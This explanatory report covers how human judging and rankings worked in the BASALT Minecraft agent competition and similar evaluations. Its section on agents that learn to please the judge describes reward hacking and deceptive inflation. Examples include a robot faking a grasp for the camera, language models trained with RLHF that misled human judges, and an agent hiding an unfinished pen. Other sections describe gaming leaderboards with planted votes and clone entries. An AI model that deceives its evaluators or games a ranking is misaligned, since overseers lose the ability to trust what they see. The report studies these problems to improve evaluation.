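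Other weaknesses of public leaderboards apply less to BASALT's final judging, which used paid judges and videos that did not name the teams. Huang and colleagues cite work in which a few hundred planted votes, among 1.7 million, changed the top of Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) adds that the site tells developers when testing begins and which alias their model has, which could make manipulation easier. Manipulation was a greater risk on BASALT's 2021 public leaderboard, where competitors could vote, than in the final judging. More relevant to paid judging, Huang and colleagues also cite a finding that replacing 10% of votes with random ones, which is the effect of workers clicking without watching, can move a model by up to five places.

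### What new entrants can change

Adding a competitor can change the scores of agents that have not themselves changed. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), which ranks language models by having them debate each other, adding one model moved DeepSeek V3's Bradley-Terry score from 1963.0 to 1981.0 but its TrueSkill score only from 492.0 to 489.4. The researchers take this as a reason to prefer TrueSkill. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two scales have different units and an arbitrary zero. If the new model raised every Bradley-Terry score by 18 points, the gaps between models, which are what matter, stayed the same.

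Near copies of existing entrants, called clones, cause more trouble. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Elo ratings are vulnerable to this redundancy, and that voting theory has a principle that adding a copy of a candidate should not affect how the others rank. In simulations for *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), researchers added eight clones to a set of eight agents, with each clone ranked directly above or below its original, and ranking errors generally increased.

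BASALT's rule is also sensitive to clones, as the 2021 leaderboard shows. Suppose a second team had entered near copies of KAIROS's four agents, rated just below the originals, and no other rating had changed. The waterfall task would then have two outstanding agents instead of one, which would raise the average and spread of its ratings and lower KAIROS's score there from 2.81 to about 2.06. Overall, KAIROS would drop from first place to third, with about 0.48, behind obsidian on 0.55 and NotYourRL on 0.50.

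Average rank has the opposite fault. The same copy would lift KAIROS from fourth to third by pushing mina down a place on two tasks. Fourteen copies would put KAIROS first. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier demonstration of this trick on language-model leaderboards, where a developer can raise a model's rank by also entering many slightly weaker versions of it.

Repeated votes have a similar effect to repeated entrants. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) points out that in a standard Bradley-Terry or Elo fit, each repeated judgment of the same match counts in full, however little new information it adds. The paper proposes giving less weight to comparisons that closely resemble others. For BASALT, the obvious case is a pair of recordings that several judges watched, since the rating counts each judge's answer as if it came from a new episode.

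Near copies are a realistic concern in BASALT even if nobody tries to cheat. Shah and colleagues report that only about five teams in 2021 used their own methods, and the rest modified or extended the organisers' baseline. Having many similar agents brings the average score close to the baseline's and narrows the spread, so an agent that does something different can score far above or below zero. The same agents, with the same videos and judges, could have received noticeably different scores if fewer teams had started from the baseline.

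## Whether judges agree, and what they reward

The ratings and scores are calculated as if every judge's answer were correct. If another judge watching the same two videos would often have answered differently, an agent's score depends partly on which judges accepted the job. Judges can also agree on the wrong player, for example if they all prefer the one who moves smoothly to the one who built the better house. Researchers call agreement between judges reliability, and answers have validity when they measure what the task asks for.

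### Correcting agreement for luck

Suppose two judges watch the same 100 matches and give the same answer in 70 of them. Some of that agreement is luck. If each judge answers "left" 30% of the time, "draw" 40% and "right" 30%, two judges answering at random in those proportions would both say "left" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of matches, "draw" in 16% and "right" in 9%. They would agree in 34% of matches by chance.

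Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), for which two researchers separately coded the same 100 videos, gives the formula as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, κ = (0.70 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.55, so the judges got a little over halfway from guessing to perfect agreement. A kappa of 0 means they did no better than chance.

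Kappa assumes that the same two people judged everything. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) warns that using it for any other design gives an invalid figure without any sign that something is wrong. BASALT had 65 judges in 2022, each of whom saw different matches, so it needs Krippendorff's alpha, which allows any number of judges and missing answers. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) defines it as

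α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between answers to the same match, and D_e is the disagreement between answers paired at random from the whole set. If any two different answers count as one unit of disagreement, D_o is 0.30 and D_e is 0.66 in the example, so alpha is also 0.55.

Alpha can also treat some disagreements as worse than others. "Left" against "right" is a reversal, while "left" against "draw" may only mean that one judge saw a small difference that the other ignored. A common choice is to square the distance between the answers, so that a reversal counts four times as much as a disagreement between a draw and a side. D_e is then 1.20. If all 30 disagreements in the example are between a draw and a side, D_o is 0.30 and alpha is 0.75. If 10 of the 30 are reversals, D_o is 0.60 and alpha falls to 0.50, although the judges still agree in 70 matches out of 100.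 The weighted version suits BASALT better because a reversal distorts a ranking more than a stray draw does.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) gives the conventional thresholds for alpha, which are above 0.667 for tentative conclusions and above 0.80 for strong claims. These are strict for a ranking, because a ranking averages hundreds of answers. Collecting more answers will fix disagreement that comes from judges' occasional mistakes. But if judges disagree because some care about style and others about finishing, more answers will only give a more precise average for that group of judges, and another group may have a different average.

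### Draws

The share of draws affects what any agreement figure means. This table uses the 2022 draw counts from Milani and colleagues and the 80% rate they report for 2021. The last two columns are calculations that assume "left" and "right" were equally common.

| Year and task | Draws | Share of answers | Agreement by chance | Kappa if judges agreed 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, all tasks | | 80% | 66% | 0.12 |
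| 2022, FindCave | 201 of 722 | 28% | 34% | 0.55 |
| 2022, MakeWaterfall | 210 of 682 | 31% | 33% | 0.55 |
| 2022, CreateVillageAnimalPen | 404 of 914 | 44% | 35% | 0.54 |
| 2022, BuildVillageHouse | 320 of 731 | 44% | 35% | 0.54 |

With 80% draws, two judges would agree on two matches out of three by guessing, so 70% agreement would be barely better than chance. In an extreme case from *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), people checking chatbot conversations for explicit references to a relationship between the human and the AI agreed 95.57% of the time, but alpha was only 0.101. The paper explains that alpha can be low despite high raw agreement when one answer dominates.

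The agents improved and the judges changed between the two years, and either could have reduced the draws. Milani and colleagues write that all the 2022 agents could find their way around and differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. The judges were a few contractors in the first year and Mechanical Turk workers in the second.

The organisers also added two expert humans and a random agent to the pool, which created lopsided matches. Of the 136 possible pairs, 45 include at least one of these three. If all of those matches had a winner and the other pairs kept the old 80% draw rate, the overall draw rate would have been about 54%, assuming each pair played equally often. The new opponents could explain at most about half to three-quarters of the fall, depending on the task. They probably explain less, because the pairing software favoured close matches.

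Draws may have fallen because better agents gave judges clearer differences to judge, which is what a competition needs. But if the new judges were just more willing to name a winner, different groups of people would give different answers about the same two videos. Milani and colleagues report no test in which both groups judged the same videos, so the fall in draws is weak evidence that the evaluation became more reliable.

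A draw also doesn't show how well the agents did. Judges can call a draw between two agents that both wander round the village for twelve minutes, or between two experts who both build fine houses. The ratings can still separate these pairs, because the experts beat almost everyone else, but the draw rate alone cannot. The direct questions on the waterfall form distinguish the two cases, but for the 320 house draws a researcher would have to read the justifications.

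How draws are counted can also make judges look more or less consistent. In the 70% example, if every disagreement had one judge calling a draw and the other picking a side, leaving out all matches in which either judge called a draw gives 100% agreement. If 10 of the 30 disagreements are reversals, it gives 80%. *WorldMark* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate interactive video, shows the effect in real answers. Forty people compared pairs of videos, and the researchers checked how often their preferences matched automatic measures. On one of the weakest measures, the match was 79.4% with ties left out, and it rises to about 82% if ties count as agreement. Across ten measures, the match was lower where ties were more common (a correlation of −0.76), perhaps because people call more ties when the videos are hard to tell apart, and the remaining choices are then harder too.

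### What the BASALT answers could show

The organisers' papers on the two competitions report neither an agreement coefficient nor how many matches more than one judge saw. Agreement is hard to measure mainly because the design spreads few answers over many matches. Each task has 1,360 possible matches (136 pairs of agents on ten seeds) but received between 682 and 914 answers, so most matches had one judge or none.

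Some matches should still have been judged more than once. If the software had picked pairs and seeds at random, between about 120 and 200 matches on each task would have received two or more answers, or roughly 600 over the four tasks. The real number is probably higher, because the software kept returning to pairs with uncertain ratings. Each released record identifies the two videos, so a researcher could find the repeated matches, discard any in which the same worker answered twice, and calculate alpha. (*WorldMark* could not calculate a similar coefficient, because its records hold each person's totals and not which pair produced which answer.) If alpha were near 0.55, 600 repeated matches would measure it to within about 0.06, and 100 matches on one task to within about 0.14.

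Alpha from accidental repeats would probably be lower than alpha for all pairs, because the software tends to choose pairs whose outcome is hard to predict, and judges disagree most about close matches. An organiser could get a fair figure by picking matches at random and sending each to a second judge.

Even then, it would be hard to find out why judges disagreed. In the BEDD paper, Milani and colleagues say they collected no demographic information about the judges, partly to protect their identities, and acknowledge that they therefore can't study the influence of demographics. They also used only English task descriptions, and suggest that language and culture may affect human feedback. A researcher cannot tell from such data whether, for instance, experienced Minecraft players are stricter about building materials than people who barely passed the quiz.

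### How well people agree on other videos

People agree most when the question has a definite answer. For *PROVE* (2026), an evaluation method for robots that move about and handle objects, one annotator used a fixed rubric to mark recorded attempts as successes or failures. A second annotator relabelled 1,000 of them and gave the same label 95.4% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.91 if half the attempts were successes and about 0.74 if 90% were.

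Choosing the better of two videos is harder. *R2S-Eval* (2026) had three annotators compare 200 pairs of robot videos in each of two settings, judging smoothness, continuity, use of force and whether the robot completed the task. All three chose the same video in 78.5% of pairs in one setting and 80.0% in the other. Because unanimity among three people is stricter than agreement between two, these rates correspond to two annotators agreeing on about 86% of pairs on average, or a kappa of a little over 0.7 if guessing would produce 50% agreement.

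This result is useful for BASALT because of the mix of pairs. Both robots succeeded in about a third of them, both failed in another third, and only one succeeded in the rest. Even if the annotators were unanimous on every pair with one success in the first setting, they must have been unanimous on at least 68% of the others, where guessing would give 25%. So people can often agree on which of two successes, or two failures, is better. That supports the BASALT organisers' belief that comparisons can capture differences between attempts that a pass-or-fail label would miss. But the annotators could not call a draw, and the same three people judged every pair.

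Grades produce less agreement, at least at first. The people who graded AI-generated robot videos from 1 to 5 for *RoboJudge* (2026) began with four practice rounds of 100 videos each. After each round, reviewers compared the grades with the written definitions and gave feedback. Exact agreement between annotators rose from 32.8% to 52.9%, and agreement within one point rose from 76.2% to 92.1%. Much of the initial disagreement was therefore about what the grades meant. Even after the training, a second annotator reviewed each grade and an expert settled the final label.

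BASALT's judges passed a quiz and could consult example videos, but nobody compared their early answers and discussed the differences. Their task also allowed draws, involved longer recordings and covered vaguer qualities, such as whether a house matches a village. Agreement on a single BASALT answer is probably lower than in *R2S-Eval*. It is probably closer to the alpha of 0.624 that six people reached labelling progress in gameplay videos for *PlaySuite* (2026), although that study used a different kind of question.

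### What the specific questions reveal

Even if the judges agreed closely, that would not show what they were rewarding. Their answers to the specific questions give some evidence, because they show where an agent's overall score came from.

GoUp, the 2022 winner, is the best example. Its agent made waterfalls nearly as often as the human experts but did worse on every other question, including the one about the picture. Its overall rating was 1.21, against 1.94 and 2.42 for the experts, so judges did not treat just any waterfall as a complete success. This counts in favour of the overall choice, since the task asks for a beautiful waterfall and a scenic view of it.

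On the cave task, GoUp's agent searched sensibly, going to places likely to have caves, but had trouble finding the caves. Milani and colleagues suggest that its cave detector was the weak part, which an overall rating could not have shown. GoUp had trained that detector on 10,000 hand-labelled images, compared with 4,000 for its animal detector, so a lack of data may not have been the cause.

The answers to specific questions are less certain than the overall ratings, because their chart uses only the 394 comparisons among six agents. Each agent appears in about 131 of these, or roughly 33 per task. If an agent succeeds half the time on a yes-or-no question, the standard error with 33 comparisons is about 9 percentage points. Large gaps, such as GoUp's on the waterfall picture, are more trustworthy than small ones.

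Some questions measure little on their own. The random agent can score well on "least harm" by doing no damage, and an agent that stood still for twelve minutes would do even better. The question is informative only when the agent has built something, because levelling the ground and placing blocks can damage the village. On the house form, harm is also the only question that judges answer about each player separately. Averaging all the specific answers into a single score would reward inactivity, but in the overall choice a judge can give harm no weight when neither player did anything.

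The justifications show a little of how judges weigh one quality against another. One judge criticised the right player's choice of blocks but still called that player better overall for managing to build a house. That judge put having a house before matching the village. Milani and colleagues suggest that the specific answers could show which qualities most influence the overall choice, but they analyse only each agent's average on each quality. A researcher could fit a model that predicts the overall choice from the other answers, but one person gives all the answers within a few minutes, and a judge who already prefers the left player may also mark that player up on style. Predicting one judge's overall choice from another judge's specific answers would be safer, but this again requires matches with two judges.

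### The tone of the justifications

Milani and colleagues also used software to classify the text of all the justifications as positive, neutral or negative. The main text of the BEDD paper appears to swap the neutral and negative columns for the agents and for the cave task, so the figures here come from the appendix.

| Agent in the match | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
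| Human2 | 91.8% | 2.9% | 5.4% | 2.43 |
| Human1 | 91.6% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 2.17 |
| GoUp | 73.8% | 7.5% | 18.7% | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | 65.7% | 9.4% | 24.9% | 0.13 |
| Baseline | 65.0% | 9.0% | 26.0% | −0.32 |
| Random | 63.2% | 8.3% | 28.5% | −1.35 |

The order matches the ranking, but tone is a crude measure. Each justification covers both players and explains why one is better, so a positive text about a match with the random agent probably praises its opponent. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found significant differences in tone only between the humans and the programs. They found none between the random agent and GoUp, whose overall scores are 2.08 apart. Milani and colleagues think judges may have been kinder because they knew the videos came from players in a competition.

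The tone of the justifications also varied by task. They were positive in 79.6% of cave, 76.1% of waterfall, 62.8% of house and 56.7% of pen comparisons. The researchers suggest that on harder tasks both agents had faults for the judge to mention. This fits the higher draw rates on the pen and house tasks, and is some evidence that many of those draws were between two agents that both failed.

### Human-likeness

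Judges who answered the 2022 question about human-likeness may have let human-likeness influence their overall choice, although none of the tasks requires it. One judge of a pen comparison wrote that the player on the right "did nothing and still behaved like a bot", treating bot-like behaviour as a fault in itself.

It is unclear what judges meant by "human-like". Milani and colleagues ask whether a human-like agent should behave like someone at a keyboard or like someone physically present in the world, and whether it should resemble a novice or an expert. The choice affects which behaviour counts as human-like, because a novice misplaces blocks, wanders off and comes back, while an expert may build a wall as regularly as a script does. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) reports that researchers have tried to formalise such qualities, but most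 adapt the Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a human. This lets researchers avoid defining human-likeness, but leaves each judge to apply their own definition.

People can still rank agents by how human-like they seem. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), evaluators each watched about 17 pairs of videos and chose the more human-like video in each pair. Videos of real people won 74% of their comparisons, a behavioural cloning agent won 43%, and SAC, a standard reinforcement learning method, won 14%. With the paper's technique for making agents act like people, SAC rose to 61%, and the best agent reached 71%. A separate Turing-style test gave nearly the same order, so the judgments were consistent. The results also show that a designer can make an agent look much more human by changing how it acts. If BASALT's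 judges let that impression affect their overall choice, the same change could win matches even if the agent didn't build better houses.

In 2021, human-likeness had separate comparisons and a prize, and KAIROS won both that prize and the competition. Its agent learned to move to a good place to build by imitating recorded human players. Walking takes up much of an episode, which may be why the agent looked human despite its many hand-designed parts. One team winning both prizes does not show that people confuse looking human with doing well, since the better agent may also have been the more human-like. A sharper test would use the 2022 answers to find matches where the judge preferred one player on every task-specific question and the other on human-likeness. If the more human-like player often won those matches, human-likeness was influencing the ranking.

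A program that learns from comparisons may pick up the same shortcut. The 2021 team NotYourRL trained a model to predict which of two short clips people would prefer. For lack of time, the team generated the preferences by rule, always ranking clips of humans above clips of agents, agents above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks. Yet training an agent to score well with the model brought no visible improvement, and the team left the model out of its final entry. A model can do well on such labels by recognising how people move, without learning what a good waterfall is. The team similarly explained that the examples were easy to tell apart but may not have carried enough information about the task.

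### GoUp's scripted houses

GoUp scored 1.11 on the house task, and no other team scored above 0.04. Its agent walked around using OpenAI's VPT model, which the team had trained further on recordings of people looking for caves. An image classifier trained on 10,000 pictures looked for flat ground. A script then tried a few actions and checked how the picture changed to confirm that the ground was flat. It could also dig or place blocks to level the ground. If that failed, the agent looked elsewhere. Once it had a site, hand-written routines built the pillars, walls and doors. The agent used the screen image to work out which stage it had reached, and a method that finds straight lines in pictures to keep itself facing the right way.

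The judges saw only the house, and by that standard GoUp deserved to win because its agent built better houses than the other entrants' agents on those seeds. But the win is not evidence that a program can learn to build a house from human feedback, which was the ability the organisers wanted to encourage. The agent learned from people how to move and what to look for, but programmers wrote the routines it used to build walls. Building a bridge or a barn would require new routines.

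Milani and colleagues discuss this tension. Earlier MineRL competitions tried to resolve it with strict rules about methods, but organisers then had to check compliance and keep explaining what was allowed. BASALT allowed any method and added research prizes. Five advisers each read the teams' descriptions, watched a video and chose one team, with the option of looking at its score. UniTeam and KABasalt got two votes each, KAIROS got one and GoUp got none. KABasalt and KAIROS had both scored below the organisers' own baseline. The organisers said KAIROS had followed the purpose of the competition most closely, because it had people compare videos during training and learned a reward from their choices.

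Two sets of prizes reward both things but do not measure general ability. A surprise task would come closer to measuring it. The organisers already retrained the finalists' agents from their code, so they could also have given that code demonstrations of a fifth task that entrants had never seen. Unlike a set of house-building routines, a method that learns from people could attempt the new task at once. This would require more computing and judging, and teams would have to write training code that works without their help.

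### Agents that learn to please the judge

Hand-written routines can win without showing the intended ability, but they do produce a real house. An agent that learns from the judges' approval poses a different problem, because it may learn only to look successful.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in which a person watched pairs of short clips of an agent and chose the better clip in each. A program then worked out the reward function that best explained the choices, and the agent trained to earn that reward. With about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. Another robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators could not judge depth from the flat image, so the researchers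 added thick white lines to the scene, which solved this particular problem.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses the same problem mathematically. If a person sees only part of what happens, training on their choices favours whatever behaviour looks best to them. The paper proves that when such training produces behaviour worse than the best available, at least one of two faults is present. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes the person overestimate its results. In overjustification, it does the job less well because it spends effort showing the person its good work.

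In BASALT, an agent might leave the far side of a pen open and end the episode facing the finished near side, which would be deceptive inflation. It would be overjustification if the agent kept circling the pen to show every side while the animals outside wandered off.

Evidence for how often this happens in practice is weaker than the theory. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is learned from people's judgments. In tests with human judges, the trained models were better at convincing the judges that an answer was right, but no better at the tasks.

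The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found serious faults in the set-up. The researchers' code cut the stories so short that in about 86 to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer. The reward model, which stood in for the human judge during training, did not see the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding convincing. The re-examination repeated one of the experiments with a newer model and the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had brought no gain. With the shortened stories, the newer model stayed close to guessing, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

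This re-examination covered only one setting and did not repeat the tests with people. Its authors accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and question only the evidence that ordinary training leads models to do so. Their corrected experiment is encouraging for evaluators, because training for approval worked when the judge had the information needed to check the answer. A judge of a Minecraft video often has less information, because the video shows only the agent's first-person view.

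BASALT's results so far should be fairly safe from this problem. The teams did not have the final judges' answers when they trained their agents, and most did not train on live human comparisons. The risk will grow if researchers use the released comparisons to train reward models for new agents, as Milani and colleagues hope. An agent trained that way could learn the blind spots of the 2022 judges, and new judges watching from the same camera would share them. Agreement between judges would not reveal the problem, because they would all see only the closed side of the pen.

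Giving the final judges a view that the agent did not train against would help. The annotators for *PROVE* saw the end of each robot's attempt from several cameras and could replay the whole recording when they were unsure. This would be simpler in Minecraft, where an organiser could save the world when the episode ends and let the judge walk around the pen.

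## Juries, graders and public votes in other games

BASALT's judges saw only what the player's camera showed, and their scores were meaningful only within the group of agents compared. Other designs avoid one or both of these problems, but usually have drawbacks of their own. In one Minecraft competition, judges walk around the things they score. Other projects ask people to mark short recordings as successes or failures, to rank computer characters by how believable they are, or to vote online for the better-looking of two builds.

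### A jury for Minecraft settlements

Entrants in the Generative Design in Minecraft (GDMC) competition write a program that builds a whole settlement on a map they have never seen. The program reads the map as a three-dimensional grid of blocks and changes the blocks directly, without playing the game. According to *Impressions of the GDMC AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (2021), the competition has run every year since 2018. Its judges include architects, city planners, game designers, AI researchers and volunteers who applied.

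Salge, Green and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft*, describe the first round, which had four entries. The organisers ran each program once on three maps: fairly level ground split by a river, a dense jungle and a mountainous island. Eight expert judges then walked through the finished settlements in the game's creative mode, where monsters cannot kill the player. Each judge gave every program a score from 0 to 10 in four categories:

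- Adaptability: how well the settlement suits its terrain.
- Functionality: what it offers players and villagers, such as food, safety and usable paths.
- Evocative narrative: how well it tells a story about the people who live there.
- Aesthetics: whether it avoids design errors that a person would notice at once.

The GDMC organisers gave the judges sample questions for each category. One, reprinted in *Generative Design in Minecraft (GDMC), Settlement Generation Competition* (2018), is whether the structures use the available materials and suit the biome. BASALT's judges had to decide something similar about a village house.

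The scale has written reference points, so a score can be understood without comparing it to other entries. A 5 means a naive human could have built the settlement, 6 to 9 means expert work that a group of planners and architects might produce over a year, and 10 means the result is better than experts could manage. The winning program averaged 4.38 and the others 3.08, 2.55 and 2.20, so the judges rated even the best entry a little below what a naive human could build.

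Seven of the eight judges put the same program first, and the average correlation between two judges' scores was 0.51. Averaging makes the combined score much steadier than any one judge. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of k judges has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between two judges. With eight judges and r = 0.51 this is 0.89, which is the correlation to expect with the average of another eight similar judges.

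Correlation ignores the level of the scores, however. If one judge gives three programs 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is perfect, but only the second judge thinks that a person could have built any of them. The correlation of 0.51 is therefore better evidence for the ranking of the programs than for their scores on the written scale.

Later scores also cast doubt on the scale. *Believable Minecraft Settlements by Means of Decentralised Iterative Planning* (2023) reports that its program scored 6.83 for narrative and 7.08 for aesthetics, compared with 3.17 and 4.21 for the 2018 winner. If the scale is read literally, those scores mean the judges saw a year's work by professionals. They may instead have graded the program against other programs, or against what they expected of one. The 2018 judges scored no human-built settlement alongside the entries, so there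 is no record of how they would have scored expert work. BASALT's recordings of human experts are a better reference point than a written description, because judges have to compare the agents with the recordings.

The overall score is a plain average of the four categories, without BASALT's normalisation, so the category with the widest gaps between entries affects the overall score most. In 2018 the winner led the runner-up by 2.61 points on adaptability and 0.42 on aesthetics, and adaptability accounted for half of its overall lead.

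Judging takes a lot of work. Hervé and Salge's *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation* (2021) reports that 8 judges returned scores in 2018, 11 in 2019 and 8 in 2020, and that only some of the jury send back a complete evaluation. (PCG is procedural content generation, the making of game content by algorithm.) *Automated Isovist Computation for Minecraft* (2022) reports 20 submissions for 2021. With three maps per submission, a judge who visited every settlement that year had 60 to explore. Each judge gives one score per category after seeing all three maps, so the scores don't show whether a program failed on just one of them.

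Hervé and Salge also tested whether code could predict the jury's scores. They counted features such as light sources, defensive blocks, food and different block types, and found that some of these counts, including the variety of blocks, were related to the human scores. None of the entrants had been trying to raise these counts, but a program could exploit them as easily as a count of placed blocks in BASALT. Salge and colleagues had refused to set numerical criteria because they expected entrants to optimise for them.

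### Marking a recording as success or failure

A judge who only has to decide whether an agent carried out an instruction can work much faster than a jury. The AI company DeepMind tried this kind of judging with agents in the Playhouse, a simulated house with furniture and movable objects. One player, the setter, asks a question or gives an instruction, such as to take a ball from a shelf, and the other, the solver, responds.

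In DeepMind's most direct test, people gave an agent instructions in real time and judged its responses. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Interactive Agents Team, 2022) reports about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent, or roughly 183 hours of play. The results were hard to interpret because people gave easier instructions to weaker agents.

The researchers replaced most of this with the Standardised Test Suite, which works in five steps:

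1. They pick scenarios from recordings of two people playing together, ten in each of 16 categories.
2. The software replays the recording up to a chosen moment, for example just after the setter has given the instruction.
3. The agent takes over and acts on its own for a fixed time. It does this ten times per scenario, which gives 1,600 recordings per agent.
4. A person watches each recording and marks the first moment of success or failure.
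5. The agent's score is the percentage of recordings that end in success.

The suite took less than a sixth of the human time that live testing did. On the figures above, that is at most about 30 hours per agent, or a little over a minute per recording. BASALT took 273 hours for 17 agents, or about 16 hours each, so the suite did not take less human time per agent, but its score does not depend on which other agents took part. DeepMind used the suite on more than 500 agents.

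The suite ranked agents much as live testing did, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The correlation with live testing was 0.64 for scripted tasks that code could score, and 0.46 for the measure the agents trained on, which was how well they predicted recorded human actions. A follow-up, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), reports that agents trained on the rewards of six scripted tasks scored poorly on the suite, presumably because they could not cope with the variety of real requests.

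To check the markers, the organisers mixed in recordings whose correct answers they knew. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, was close to 90%. If markers were wrong equally often in both directions, the gaps between agents would shrink by a fifth, as they would in BASALT if a fifth of the answers were random. But expert players scored close to 100%, so the errors probably fall mostly on unclear attempts.

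Ordinary people averaged only about 73% on the same scenarios. The researchers reviewed 100 of the human attempts that markers had failed and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| The player made no attempt | 25 |
| The player was clumsy or inattentive | 19 |
| The player ran out of time | 13 |
| The player could not control the character | 2 |
| The marker was very strict about what counted | 15 |
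| The case was ambiguous, for example about a colour | 15 |
| The marker failed a clear success | 11 |

Markers thus account for 41 of the 100 failures. Correcting only the clear mistakes would raise the human average by about 3 points, and reversing all 41 would raise it by about 11. An agent that matches the 73% human average has matched a group of players who often did not try. BASALT has the opposite fault, a human baseline that is too strong, because its human scores come from two experts who knew exactly what the organisers wanted.

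Pass-or-fail scoring suits an instruction such as "touch the candle with the pillow" better than a task such as building a village house, where most attempts are partial successes. The method also needs a game that can restart from an exact saved moment. The setter does nothing after the agent takes over, so the suite cannot test a conversation.

### Game experts and time limits in SIMA

Google DeepMind used the same kind of marking in commercial games to evaluate SIMA, an agent that follows short spoken-style instructions such as "go to your ship" using the screen, keyboard and mouse. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes 1,485 tasks in seven environments, most of them meant to take less than about ten seconds. Code scored as many tasks as it could, partly by reading on-screen text, such as the text shown when the player collects wood, and people judged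 the rest.

These judges had played the game they were rating for at least 16 hours, a much stricter requirement than BASALT's quiz. Usually five judges rated each video. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right 99% of the time when each judge is right 90% of the time, and 84% of the time when each is right 70% of the time. More ratings do not help when an instruction is ambiguous, because all five judges face the same unclear case.

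The researchers told judges to be strict and fail any agent that did something irrelevant before completing the task. On a set of tasks in the space-exploration game No Man's Sky, experienced human players passed only 60% of the time, against 34% for SIMA and 11% for a version of SIMA that was not given the instructions. The judges did not know that some of the players were people. One person failed for opening the starship menu after an instruction to recharge the mining beam. Players who look around before acting fail under this rule, so the 60% reflects the rule as well as the players' ability.

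The version without instructions is a baseline, like BASALT's random agent. If it had scored nearly as well as SIMA, the tasks would have tested whether an agent could guess what to do from the scene.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) kept five ratings per video for the successor agent and used human raters in six games, for tasks that were hard to score with code. The paper reports that SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA's success rate and came close to the human players, with similar results on tasks scored by people and tasks scored by code.

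How close it came to human players depends on whether time limits are applied. Some tasks had a limit of three seconds, and people often ran out of time because they were not yet paying attention, the connection lagged or the controls were awkward. The researchers therefore plotted human results both with and without the limits. The results without limits are the better estimate of whether people can do the tasks. The results with limits are a fair comparison only if speed matters to the user. BASALT's limits put much less pressure on people, who on average took little more than half the time allowed even for the house-building task.

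SIMA 2's automatic tests also require the agent to recognize when it has finished, as BASALT's cave task explicitly did. In some tasks the agent fails if it keeps acting for too long after succeeding. These changes made the tests harder, and the original SIMA scores lower on them than it did in 2024, so percentages from the two papers are not comparable.

### Ranking characters for believability

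*Generative Agents* (2023) evaluated whether computer characters behave like believable people. The researchers put 25 characters in a small simulated town, each run by a language model that keeps a record of what the character has seen, draws conclusions from it and makes plans. After two days of game time, they interviewed the characters, asking questions such as "What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?"

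*Generative Agents: Interactive Simulacra of Human Behavior* used 100 human judges, recruited through Prolific at 15 dollars an hour. Each judge watched a replay of one character's life, with access to the character's memories, then ranked five sets of answers to the same questions from most to least believable. One set came from the full system, three came from versions with parts of the memory switched off, and one was written by a crowd worker who had watched the same replay. Sessions lasted about half an hour, so the judges' pay came to about 750 dollars in total.

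The study used TrueSkill to turn the 100 rankings into ratings. Unlike BASALT, it used TrueSkill's support for matches with more than two players. One ranking of five contains the results of ten pairwise comparisons.

| Source of the answers | Rating | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 | 0.72 |
| No conclusions | 26.88 | 0.69 |
| No conclusions or plans | 25.64 | 0.68 |
| Crowd worker | 22.95 | 0.69 |
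| No memory at all | 21.21 | 0.70 |

The paper describes the gap between the first and last rows as an effect of 8.16 standard deviations. That figure is misleading because it divides the gap by σ, which shrinks as more people vote. Four times as many judges would roughly halve σ and double the reported effect without making the characters any more believable. With TrueSkill's usual settings, the ratings imply that people would prefer the full system to the version without memory about 93% of the time, and to the version without conclusions about 70% of the time. In a separate significance test on the raw rankings, every difference was reliable except the one between the crowd workers and the version with no memory.

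The human entry is a weak baseline. The researchers checked that the workers' answers were coherent and in character, and had four sets rewritten, but said they did not mean the entry to represent the best a person could do. Ranking above it shows only that the system beat one round of writing by these workers. The judges ranked interview answers, so a character that spoke well about its plans could score highly even if it behaved oddly in the town. When the researchers watched the town itself, they found such odd behavior, including characters walking into shops after closing time.

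### Public votes on builds by language models

MC-Bench is a website that Adi Singh started while he was still at school. FavTutor explains that visitors see two Minecraft builds made from the same request and vote for the one that looks better. The requests include "Frosty the Snowman" and a beach hut on a sandy shore. The models write code that places the blocks rather than playing the game, and Best of AI adds that voters do not know which model made each build. VoxelBench and MineBench are similar sites. MineBench visitors compare builds made in advance, and its ranking accounts for how certain each rating is, as Glicko-2 and TrueSkill do.

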